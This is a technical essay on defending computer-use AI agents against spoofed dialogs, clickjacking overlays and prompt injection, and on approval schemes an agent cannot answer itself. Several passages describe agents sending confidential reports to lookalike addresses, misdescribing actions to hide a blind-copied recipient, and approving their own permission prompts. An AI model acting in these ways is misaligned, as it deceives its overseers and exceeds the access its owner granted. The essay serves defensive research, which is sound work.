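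A black screenshot does not prove that a genuine system prompt is on the screen. Any program can fill the screen with black, and a malicious Android app can mark its own window as secure so that it appears black in screenshots. An agent that treated a black screenshot as evidence of a genuine prompt would be easier to fool, because a black screen is easier to fake than a realistic prompt.

An administrator could let the agent see UAC prompts the way remote-support tools do, by moving the prompts to the ordinary desktop or running the capture tool as a system service, but the risks would be the same. If the agent could also click on the prompts, it could approve requests meant for a person. When a person is supposed to decide, it is safer to keep the prompt inaccessible to the agent and have the system notify the agent that it must wait.

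## Giving an agent a verifiable account of the screen

A screenshot cannot show which program drew a prompt, so trusted software would have to give the agent that information. This would restore the output half of the trusted path for an agent that never sees the device itself.

Designers have four main options. The agent's software can hide any content that there is no reason to trust, which requires no change to the operating system. The compositor can send a record of who owns each part of the picture. The system can answer direct queries about pending prompts. Or the system and its applications can sign what they display, which requires changing the most software.

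The same attack can test all four. Suppose an agent installs updates on a company's computers and can enter an administrator's password. A dialog appears that matches the system's own password prompt in every pixel. It may be a window opened by a malicious program or part of a web page.

### Masking what the agent has no reason to trust

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a research system from October 2026 that starts with a black screen and uncovers only the parts it can trust. The system divides the work between two language models. A privileged planner chooses every action but sees only the uncovered parts. A quarantined model sees the whole screen and answers the planner's questions, but cannot act.

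1. A language model writes rules for each application or type of web page. It works from the accessibility tree, the description of an interface that screen readers use, with all the text removed, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions. A final check does read the text, but can only delete rules.
2. During the task, ordinary code applies the rules and uncovers the regions they name, such as toolbars and navigation menus. Nearly everything else stays black.
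3. The planner chooses an action from the masked screenshot. If it needs something from a black region, it asks the quarantined model for a value of a particular type, such as a date or a package name, and receives a placeholder.
4. Before the planner can read the value or use it in an action with consequences, SA-CUA checks it against a source the page does not control, such as the user's instructions or contact book. Whatever works out the expected answer never sees the page's answer, so the page cannot argue for its own.
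5. A policy check blocks clicks on black regions, and blocks typing while the selected field is under the mask.

In 65 of the test tasks, an attacker presented a harmful command as a necessary step. These attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 46.2 per cent of the time with one model as planner and 38.5 per cent with another. None succeeded against SA-CUA, in these tasks or in any other test. With the same two planners, SA-CUA completed 86.2 and 81.5 per cent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 95.4 and 98.5 per cent for the unprotected agent.

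Ordinary work suffered more. On 36 desktop tasks without an attacker, the completion rate fell from 58.3 per cent to 30.6 or 38.9 per cent, depending on the model. Some of these tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm. On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA exposed no free text that outsiders could have written, but it also blacked out 62 to 77 per cent of the trusted elements. Its planner used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, even with caching.

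SA-CUA's perfect security score depends on the assumption that nobody takes over a source on the user's list of trusted websites and email contacts. It also depends on the assumption that attackers can write only where outsiders normally can, such as in comments, messages and shared files. SA-CUA also uses GitHub as a reference, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

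If the false password dialog is part of a web page, it stays black and the planner cannot type into it. SA-CUA is not designed to handle a malicious program's window, because it assumes that attackers control neither the operating system's interface nor an application's own menus and toolbars. Each program supplies its own part of the accessibility tree, so a malicious one could give its dialog any description.

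Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, do the reverse and hide only what someone has marked as untrusted. They ask website owners to do the marking and found that 15 to 30 short rules were enough for each of three large sites. A language model can also infer the labels. Nikolić and colleagues reported that the model's labels agreed closely with people's, but Seip and colleagues, who used a broader definition of untrusted content, found that this method left 37 to 44 per cent of outsiders' free text visible. Hiding everything by default is safer, because if a rule is missing, the agent loses information instead of being exposed to an attack.

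Masking does not have to reduce task completion so much. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a short program for each action before it reads any hidden content. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a "Description" field, the review can supply the text but cannot change which field the agent fills in. The agent completed 53.55 per cent of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.12 per cent without protection. However, the tests included no attacks, and the researchers gave Secure-CUA a correct division of each page into trusted and untrusted parts, which SA-CUA has to work out.

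### An ownership record from the compositor

Agents can already get some information from outside the image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend that an agent's software check which app is in the foreground before and after each action, and keep a list of the apps each task should involve. But an overlay can cover an app without changing which one is in the foreground.

The compositor can also identify overlays, because it assembles the picture. With each screenshot, it could send the agent an ownership record listing every window and the program that owns it. Nitpicker and Qubes OS show people similar information as labels. Windows and macOS let programs look up a window's owner, position and stacking order, but separately from the screenshot, so the two may describe different moments. A signed record tied to the image is still a proposal, with no known implementation.

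| Field | What it must contain | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An identity assigned by the system, such as a verified package name | Call a program "System Security" |
| Bounds | The area of the image that each window occupies, as the compositor measures it | Report a false position, so that a dialog seems to belong to another program |
| Stacking order | Every window above each point, including nearly transparent ones | Lay faint text or an invisible button over a trusted window |
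| Frame number | The frame that both the image and the list came from | Swap windows between the two |
| Signature | Proof that the compositor produced both | Alter either one before it reaches the agent |

Applications should not measure their own bounds. SA-CUA found that LibreOffice reported its buttons too high by the height of the menu bar, and that some web pages attached elements to the wrong part of the accessibility tree. These errors were accidental, but a malicious program could introduce worse ones deliberately.

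The signature has to cover the image as well as the list of windows, because otherwise malware could pair a genuine list with an altered screenshot. This is a realistic danger for agents that save their screenshots where other apps can change them. The agent's software could send the compositor a fresh random number, *c*, with each request. The compositor would calculate *h*, a short fingerprint of the image, and sign (*c*, *n*, *h*, *W*), where *n* is the frame number and *W* is the list of windows. The software would then check the signature, confirm that *c* was the number it sent, and recalculate *h* from the image it received. Software with a protected connection to the compositor would not need a signature.

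The agent's software can use the record to detect both versions of the false password dialog. The record lists the window's owner as either the malicious program or the browser, and the operating system never asks for an administrator's password in a window that belongs to either. The software can therefore withhold the password without examining the picture.

### When the picture is out of date

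An accurate record of the screen does not help an agent if the windows change before it acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click in ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

In one of Xu's attacks, a program raised a hidden window over a shop's "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials. GPT-4o clicked it in 57.8 per cent of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none, but only because they aimed slightly lower, and an attacker could have moved the window to match. An ownership record sent with the screenshot would not have prevented the attack, because it would correctly have listed the browser as the owner of that spot at the time.

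Xu's defence takes another screenshot just before each click. It compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with the earlier versions, and cancels the click if they differ too much. The check added less than a tenth of a second and stopped all 180 attacks that opened or raised a window. The window list contributed little, because the raised window was already on it and it omitted notifications drawn by the compositor. A record from the compositor could cover both cases.

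The screen can still change in the short gap between the new screenshot and the click. The compositor could prevent a misdirected click because it also delivers the input. The agent's software would attach the frame number and the expected owner to each click, and the compositor would drop the click if a different window now covered that point. The compositor should not require an identical frame, because then even a clock updating on the screen could cause it to drop clicks. Typed text has no coordinates, so the compositor would have to check which window has the keyboard focus.

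*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a working tool that has no ownership record but does block input when the agent's screenshot is out of date. The tool returns the error `gui_frame_stale` with a new screenshot, and the agent has to plan again.

### An attention key for software

An attention call would let an agent open the trusted path itself, as users do under the Orange Book's B2 grade. The agent's software would ask the system, over a channel that no application can answer, whether a prompt was pending. This too is a proposal, and it could work as follows:

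1. The model decides to enter a system password or answer a system prompt.
2. Before anything happens on the screen, the agent's software makes the attention call.
3. The system replies that nothing is pending, or sends the prompt's identifier, its exact text, the program that caused it and the permitted answers.
4. If nothing is pending, the software withholds the password, whatever the screenshot shows.
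5. If a prompt is pending, the software sends the answer back over the same channel with the identifier. If a person has to decide, the agent waits.

The agent has to answer a prompt without going through the screen, because malware could trigger a genuine prompt and paint a false one over it, as it could in early test versions of Vista. The system would correctly report that a prompt was pending, but an agent that typed into the dialog it saw would give the password to the malware.

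The reply also has to separate the system's text from the requesting program's, because an app's name or its stated reason for requesting access could contain instructions aimed at the model.

Both versions of the false password dialog fail this test, because the system has no prompt pending. The call would also report prompts that screenshots omit, such as those on the Windows secure desktop. Ordinary code can make the call every time, whereas people sometimes forget to press an attention key. But the call covers only the system's own prompts, so it cannot verify that a website's login form is genuine.

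Parts of such an account already exist. WebDriver, the browser-testing standard, lets a program check whether a page has opened a dialog and read its text, although the page supplies that text. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android to keep a record of notifications and pop-ups that might vanish before an agent's next screenshot. Together with AOHP's other changes, this record raised an agent's average completion rate on 30 tasks from 54.4 to 75.6 per cent. It keeps agents from missing messages, but knowing that a pop-up appeared does not establish that the system drew it.

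### Signing what appears on the screen

Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest, only as a possible direction, that Android could cryptographically sign interface elements. No implementation is known. The system might sign a dialog's text, its layout, the name of the program that caused it and a single-use number. The agent's software would check the signature before the model could act on the dialog. Application developers could sign their own dialogs in the same way, but the agent would then need to know which developers to trust.

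A fake password dialog would have no valid signature unless its maker copied one. The single-use number prevents reuse of an old signature, but a program could still copy a genuine dialog, along with its signature, while the original was waiting for an answer. Because the signature proves who wrote the words but does not identify the window that will receive the password, a system with signed elements would still need an ownership record or a separate channel for the answer.

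Earlier researchers had machines check an interface on a person's behalf. In *IntegriScreen* (2020), a server sends a smartphone app a description of a web form, including the text and position of each element. The app compares the description with what a possibly infected computer displays, so it can catch malware that changes a currency or swaps two labels. *vWitness* (2020) uses computer vision to certify what people do on web pages, even if an attacker can alter the interface through kernel drivers. IntegriScreen needs a description of each form in advance, which is practical for a bank's payment page but not for every window on a desktop.

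| Option | False dialog in a web page | False dialog from a malicious program | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The planner never sees it | No protection | Research systems |
| Ownership record | The record names the browser | The record names the program | Window lists and a check for old frames |
| Attention call | The system reports no prompt | The system reports no prompt | Notification records and browser dialogs |
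| Signed elements | No valid signature | No valid signature, unless the program copies a prompt that is still waiting | Checks of known web forms |

### Keeping the check outside the model

A fake dialog can include the words "Verified by the operating system", or even a picture of an ownership record. If the model has to decide whether the evidence is genuine, an attacker can add counterfeit evidence to the screen.

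*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to such evidence. The experiment concerned NDAI zones, where agents for an inventor and an investor negotiate inside protected hardware that deletes everything they said if they reach no deal. The inventor's agent can safely reveal the invention only if it really is in such a zone. The hardware can supply an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running.

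Ten models each took the inventor's role, with five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four situations, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in protected hardware | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passed | 0.468 |
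| The same statement, and an attestation check that failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported statement therefore raised disclosure by nearly half. Proof added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. A passing check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models.

To compare the effects of the statement and the proof, Bottazzi and Park calculated an index for each model. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are its average scores in the first three rows, the index is

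(*d*₃ − *d*₂) / (|*d*₂ − *d*₁| + |*d*₃ − *d*₂|).

A value near 1 means the model responded mainly to the proof. A value near 0 means the statement alone had already produced most of the response, and a negative value means the proof made the model more guarded. The results ranged from −0.81 to 0.97.

The study simulated the protected hardware and the attestations, and disclosure is only an indirect measure of whether a model believes it is safe. The study also involved negotiations instead of screens, and newer models may respond differently. Still, the results give a designer little reason to pass a model the message "signature valid" and rely on the model to respond correctly.

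Ordinary code can check a signature and enforce the result, and SA-CUA also uses ordinary code to enforce its mask. The code blocks any action that breaks a rule before it reaches the computer, and the planner receives a fixed explanation that never quotes the page. If SA-CUA still cannot build a mask after three retries, it stops the task rather than show the planner an unmasked screen.

The model also does not need access to the password. Zhao and colleagues replace private values with placeholders, and a trusted component can fill in an approved field without exposing the real value to the agent. If that component also checked who owned the field, a false dialog that deceived the model would still not receive the password.

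### Hostile content behind a genuine owner

An ownership record can show that a message is in the user's real email program, but not that the sender is honest. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on commercial models with the usual safeguards. None worked on Claude Opus 5. Two worked on Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a confidential sales report to an address resembling a colleague's. SA-CUA can check an address against the user's contacts, but in one set of tests it completed only 8 per cent of the email tasks with one model and 36 per cent with the other.

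Web pages are even harder to verify, because the browser owns everything in its window. In another of Xu's attacks, the page gained a transparent layer after the screenshot. The layer redirected 44 of 45 clicks even with the defence on, because neither the picture nor the window list had changed. A compositor's record would also have missed the layer, since it would have listed only the browser.

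The browser could add its own record of which website supplied each part of a page. Google's *Chrome Security* describes a related measure, in which Chrome restricts its agent to sites relevant to the task and has a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, vet the agent's actions. But a shop's own text and its customers' reviews come from the same site, so telling them apart requires labels inside the page, like those that Nikolić and colleagues ask owners to add.

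Remote desktops have the same problem on a larger scale. The local compositor treats the whole remote desktop as one window belonging to the remote-desktop program, so a false password dialog on the remote computer is just part of that window's image. The remote computer would have to sign its own ownership record, and the remote-desktop program would have to pass it on unchanged. Signed elements might work better if the system drew each signature as a code within the image, because the code would be transmitted with it.

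Even a complete record of sources would not show whether their information is true. If a user asks an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, the only evidence that a laptop qualifies may be the seller's description. SA-CUA's developers accept that their system cannot safely complete such a purchase by itself.

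## Telling an agent's clicks from a person's and keeping approval with the person

An accurate account of the screen helps an agent decide what to do, but it does not help anyone else tell whether the agent or its owner acted. An agent working in its owner's session uses the owner's account, programs and website logins. Applications therefore treat its clicks as the owner's, and logs record them under the owner's name. If the system asks the owner to approve an action by the agent, the agent can answer the request itself.

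### A prompt that the agent can answer

Suppose an agent is sorting a user's files and tries to upload a folder to an outside address. The operating system asks the user to confirm. The agent's next screenshot shows a dialog with "Allow" and "Cancel" buttons, and the agent clicks "Allow" because the upload seems to be part of the task. The system logs the click as the user's approval, although the user never considered the upload. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction.

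A dialog could reject an agent's click by checking how the input was generated, for example with the Windows flag for injected input. But an agent does everything through synthetic input, so if every prompt rejected it, the agent would get stuck even on routine questions, such as whether to replace an old draft. A general exemption, like the one UI Access gives accessibility programs, would keep the agent working, but an answer would no longer show that a person had agreed.

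A system can avoid this dilemma by letting the agent answer questions about the task, such as which file format to use, and asking the person any question about what the agent may do. The system then has to distinguish the agent's input from the person's and receive the person's answers through a channel the agent cannot use.

A chat window that the agent reads and writes does not meet that need. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from an earlier two-week test in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

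### Separate accounts and workspaces in Windows

Microsoft treats an agent as another user of the computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the test version:

1. An administrator turns on a setting that is off by default. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer.
2. Windows creates an account for the agent and opens an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop.
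3. The agent works there while the user carries on with their own work. It can use any program installed for all users.
4. If the agent needs files from the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos folders, Windows asks the user. The choices for each agent are "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow".
5. Windows attributes everything in the workspace to the agent's identity, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

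Earlier test versions gave agents access to all six folders as soon as the setting was on. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which operates programs by clicking and typing. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says users can authorise, monitor and take over its actions. It also says that the workspace relies on security boundaries that Microsoft will defend, a promise Microsoft does not make for UAC.

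Windows keeps Copilot's account separate from the user's, so a user shutting down the computer may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" when the other user is Copilot. Microsoft lists this as a known issue.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which enforce limits set by a developer or an administrator. One form, process isolation, restricts the files and network addresses that an agent's code can reach, but the code still runs in the user's environment. Another, session isolation, gives the agent its own account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, so the agent cannot click on a prompt that appears on the user's desktop. However, Microsoft said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, so agents that work by clicking on a desktop would probably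 have to wait for a later release.

The containers became generally available in October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says Entra, the company's identity service for organisations, will "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a user's. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that policies for managing the containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were also still to come. In November, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reported that Microsoft was presenting the containers as a way for organisations to govern their agents.

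An administrator can test whether an agent is separated from the user by having the agent rename a file and checking whose name appears in the log. If it is the user's, the agent is running in the user's session. The administrator can also trigger a permission prompt and see whether the agent can answer it.

A separate Windows account doesn't help websites tell the agent from the user. If an agent logs in to a shop with the user's password, the shop's records show only the user. Many tasks also depend on a browser in which the user is already logged in, which tempts people to run the agent in their own session. Programs inside the workspace can also display prompts that the agent can answer, so Windows has to show any question about the agent's permissions on the user's desktop.

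### Phones, Macs and handing control back

Third-party agents on Android usually operate apps through the accessibility service or the debugging connection, neither of which Google designed for agents. Android's protection for sensitive buttons is meant to stop malicious accessibility services, but it also blocks an agent that uses the accessibility service without declaring itself an accessibility tool.

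On a Mac, an agent with the Accessibility permission can click in most applications, but it cannot supply a fingerprint when a decision requires Touch ID.

Apple and Google also let assistants act in apps without clicking. With Apple's App Intents, introduced in iOS 16, and Android's AppFunctions, introduced in Android 16, an app declares actions that an assistant can call by name. The request reaches the app as a call from an assistant, so nobody can mistake it for a tap. With App Intents, the developer can require the user to unlock the device or confirm the action first. Both systems cover only the actions that developers have chosen to declare.

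Computer-use products have their own rules for returning control to the user. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, asked the user to take over the browser for logins and payment details, and OpenAI said it did not collect what the user typed during that time. OpenAI also trained the model to ask before significant steps such as placing an order. Under Google's October 2025 instructions for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, the model could mark an action as needing confirmation, and the developer's program then had to ask the user before carrying it out.

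Having the user log in instead of the agent protects the password, because the model never handles it. The user must still judge whether the login page is genuine, using whatever trusted path the computer provides. A confirmation gives less protection if the model controls when it appears, because a web page that causes the model to misjudge an action may also cause it to skip the confirmation.

Developers who build their own agents often rely on the approval feature of an agent runtime, the software that connects a model to its tools. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They could test whether the approved action was the one that ran in eight approval mechanisms:

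- Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, executed what the approver had seen.
- One did so unless somebody could alter its stored data.
- Four could execute something different.

The audit could test repeated requests in seven mechanisms, none of which limited them. It did not cover proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

### Building an approval that the agent cannot give

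Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. Meeting both conditions requires a standard description of the pending action, trusted rendering, an answer the agent cannot give, and execution of exactly what the person saw. Trusted rendering means that code the requester cannot influence draws the approval request from the actual pending action.

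Their design, Agent Step-Up, puts these functions in a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent must go through to send email, make payments or change files:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, such as `send_email` with its recipients, subject and text.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description. It writes file paths out in full and email addresses in lower case, and refuses any argument it does not recognise.
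3. It checks its policy, which may allow the action, refuse it or require approval. If approval is needed, the agent receives only a reference number.
4. The gateway sends an approval card directly to the user's phone. The title names every recipient or payee, and invisible characters appear as visible codes. The agent's own explanation sits in a closed box marked as untrusted.
5. The user approves with a passkey, a signing key that the phone releases after a fingerprint, face or PIN check.
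6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway returns an error and executes nothing.

The signature ties the approval to the action, much as dynamic linking ties a payment code to an amount and a payee. If the standard description is Δ, the gateway calculates its fingerprint, *h* = H(Δ), using the hash function SHA-256. The phone then signs a message containing

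*c* = H(*v*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*),

where *v* is the version of the format, *id* identifies the request, *n* is a number for use only once, and *g* is the fingerprint of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The gateway gives each value a named field before hashing. If it simply joined them together, "12" followed by "3" would produce the same text as "1" followed by "23", and one signature could fit two requests.

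Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with the proof tool Tamarin. The main guarantees hold under three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the card, only the owner can register the first passkey, and the gateway's web page shows the card that matches the message the phone signs. When they removed any one assumption, Tamarin found a way to defeat the design. The last assumption is necessary because the phone's passkey software, like a security key, does not display what it signs.

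Agent Step-Up depends on tool calls with named arguments. A screenshot-only agent produces actions such as "click at 412, 300", which contain no recipient or amount, so the gateway could describe the click accurately without telling the user anything useful.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, address part of this problem for browsers by having trusted code read the form that a click would submit:

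1. The agent is about to click a button or press a key. Code in the browser checks whether this would submit a form or otherwise commit the user to something.
2. If so, the code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself. It ignores the button's label as a guide to what the click will do, because the website wrote the label.
3. It compares these details with the user's original instruction. The risk is high if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or gave a task that did not call for submitting anything.
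4. The browser displays the card in its own interface, where the web page cannot draw. "Deny" is the most prominent button.
5. When the request leaves the browser, the code checks its recipient and amount again. If either has changed since the approval, the browser cancels the request and shows a new card.

The agent in this design reads a list of the page's buttons and text boxes rather than screenshots. The check would suit any agent whose clicks the browser can trace to a form, but Irshad and colleagues leave screenshot-based agents for future work. The code recognises recipients and amounts mainly by the names of the form's fields, so an unusual form could produce an incomplete card.

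| | Agent Step-Up | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Tool calls with named arguments | Form submissions and similar actions in a browser |
| Who draws the request | A gateway on another computer | The browser, outside the web page |
| How the person answers | With a passkey on a phone | With a button in the browser |
| What prevents a later change | The gateway executes its stored copy | The browser checks the recipient and amount as the request leaves |
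| What must be trustworthy | The gateway and the phone | The browser and the operating system |

The fourth row would be hard to reproduce for ordinary desktop programs. A browser can read a form before submitting it, but an operating system generally cannot tell what an application will do when somebody clicks "Send". Either the application has to describe the action, which makes it part of the TCB, or the system has to wait until the program tries to open a file or contact a server. By then, the system may be unable to explain the action in terms the user would recognise.

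The button in the third row is also safe only from an agent confined to the web page. An agent that controls the whole desktop could click it, so the browser would have to reject synthetic input or show the card on something like the Windows secure desktop.

### What the trusted card changed

In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email but also blind-copies an outsider, and omits this from its description of the action. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw the trusted card, which named both recipients.

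The full test used 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that differed slightly from what an approver might expect. Models from nine companies made 6,120 decisions in all.

| What the models saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks from the card than from the agent's description. The weakest caught 13 per cent from the description, while all of them caught at least 90 per cent from the card.

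Most of the mistaken refusals came from a fault in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real email and file contents. The card displayed this text, and the models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The fault does not explain the improvement on attacks, because the card would still have caught 92 per cent of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

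Some agents already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, and in 2026 Anthropic made such a mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. The results suggest that the model should see the trusted card, not the agent's account of itself. But a model's approval is only a check by another program. Under Microsoft's specification for approving agents' actions, a model's output does not count at a stage that requires a person.

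Neither study used human subjects. Kodathala and colleagues also ran tests with simulated people, programs that compared the request with the task or made mistakes at rates the researchers chose. They tested 609 combinations of a task and an attack in which the agent lied about its action. The attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3 per cent when a careful approver saw the card. The card made no difference for a simulated person who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, but removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5 per cent. The language models decided almost equally well without the explanation, so a designer has little reason to include it.

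Irshad and colleagues found a similar pattern in 293 trials with five models operating the browser. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials without confirmation, 72 per cent with a confirmation prompt based on the button's label, and none with the Verifiable Action Card. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent without confirmation. However, the simulated user refused every request that the card marked as high risk, so the trials show that the card flagged the attacks but don't test whether people would heed it.

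Using a phone instead of showing the same card on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference to Agent Step-Up. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in all those based on the 609 combinations. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. But none of the attacks took control of the computer's display, so the local card was assumed to be as trustworthy as the phone. A phone is worth using if malware might control the computer, or if someone such as an auditor may later need to verify who approved a payment.

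### How many requests a person can judge

Even a clear card gives a dishonest or confused agent another chance each time it asks. If a person wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *k* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a person wrongly approves each harmful request with probability *p* = 0.2, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one of three is 49 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the person could wrongly approve no more than about one harmful request in 300.

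Agent Step-Up therefore limits requests. By default, an agent can have one card waiting per session and make six calls a minute, and it is locked out after three refusals. In simulations where people sometimes missed a difference, repeated requests succeeded every time without these limits and 45 to 60 per cent of the time with them. Several refusals close together in the log are the clearest sign of trouble, and the owner should find out what the agent was trying to do before unlocking it.

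Honest agents also ask for approval often. In tests without attacks, Agent Step-Up produced an average of 0.75 requests per task and the Verifiable Action Card 0.94. Somebody who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would have to answer 15 to 19 requests, nearly all of them harmless, which is how people get used to clicking OK.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated the effect by making each request raise the chance that the person would approve the next one without thinking:

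| When the system asked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

In the last row, 25 of the 31 percentage points of success came from actions the system allowed without asking. The policies' ranking also changed with the level of fatigue the researchers assumed, so the figures cannot show which policy is best. They do show that asking less often can help only if the system still asks about the actions that matter.

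Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the person to answer. Agent Step-Up's own checks take a few milliseconds, but an agent working overnight may wait until morning for an answer. Such waits give people a reason to approve everything in advance or turn the requests off.

### Permissions granted in advance

An owner can avoid many approval requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may access. Microsoft's October announcement gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. Its container lets it change the website's files and read the production server's settings, but not alter those settings. If the agent tries to alter them because that seems the quickest way to finish, Windows blocks the change without a prompt, so the owner isn't interrupted and can't approve it by mistake.

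Limits on files and network addresses are too coarse for some decisions. An agent with permission to use an email service can write to the wrong person, and one with access to a bank's website can pay the wrong account. Agent Step-Up offers a narrower permission for such decisions. When approving a card, the user can tick "allow similar", which covers later calls to the same tool in the same session. The amount may vary up to a limit and free text may vary up to a set length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must stay the same. The permission expires and has a maximum number of uses.

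These permissions extend the effect of bad decisions as well as good ones. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to reuse a permission for a different recipient. When the person read the cards but sometimes missed a change, the permission cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero, because the gateway detected the new recipient. When the person often approved without reading, the permission raised the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

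Microsoft says users should be able to review and approve an agent's plan. Approving it only at the start is a compromise, because a plan such as "pay this month's invoices" does not fix the payees or the amounts. An agent that reads a forged invoice halfway through can stay within the plan and still send money to a thief.

The three methods work best together. A container can keep the agent away from anything the task does not need. Narrow standing permissions can cover repeated actions with a known recipient, and individual cards can cover new payees, deletions and anything else that is hard to undo. The system also needs a limit on the total, or an agent could split a large payment into small ones that each need no approval. Agent Step-Up requires new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes. With this limit on, no simulated attempt to split a payment succeeded.

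The settings that define these permissions need the same protection as the approvals. An agent working in its owner's session could open the settings page and select "Allow always" for itself, and the system would then stop showing prompts. Microsoft keeps a container's policy outside the agent's control for this reason. On a computer without such separation, any change that gives an agent more access should require confirmation the agent cannot provide, such as a fingerprint or an approval on the owner's phone.
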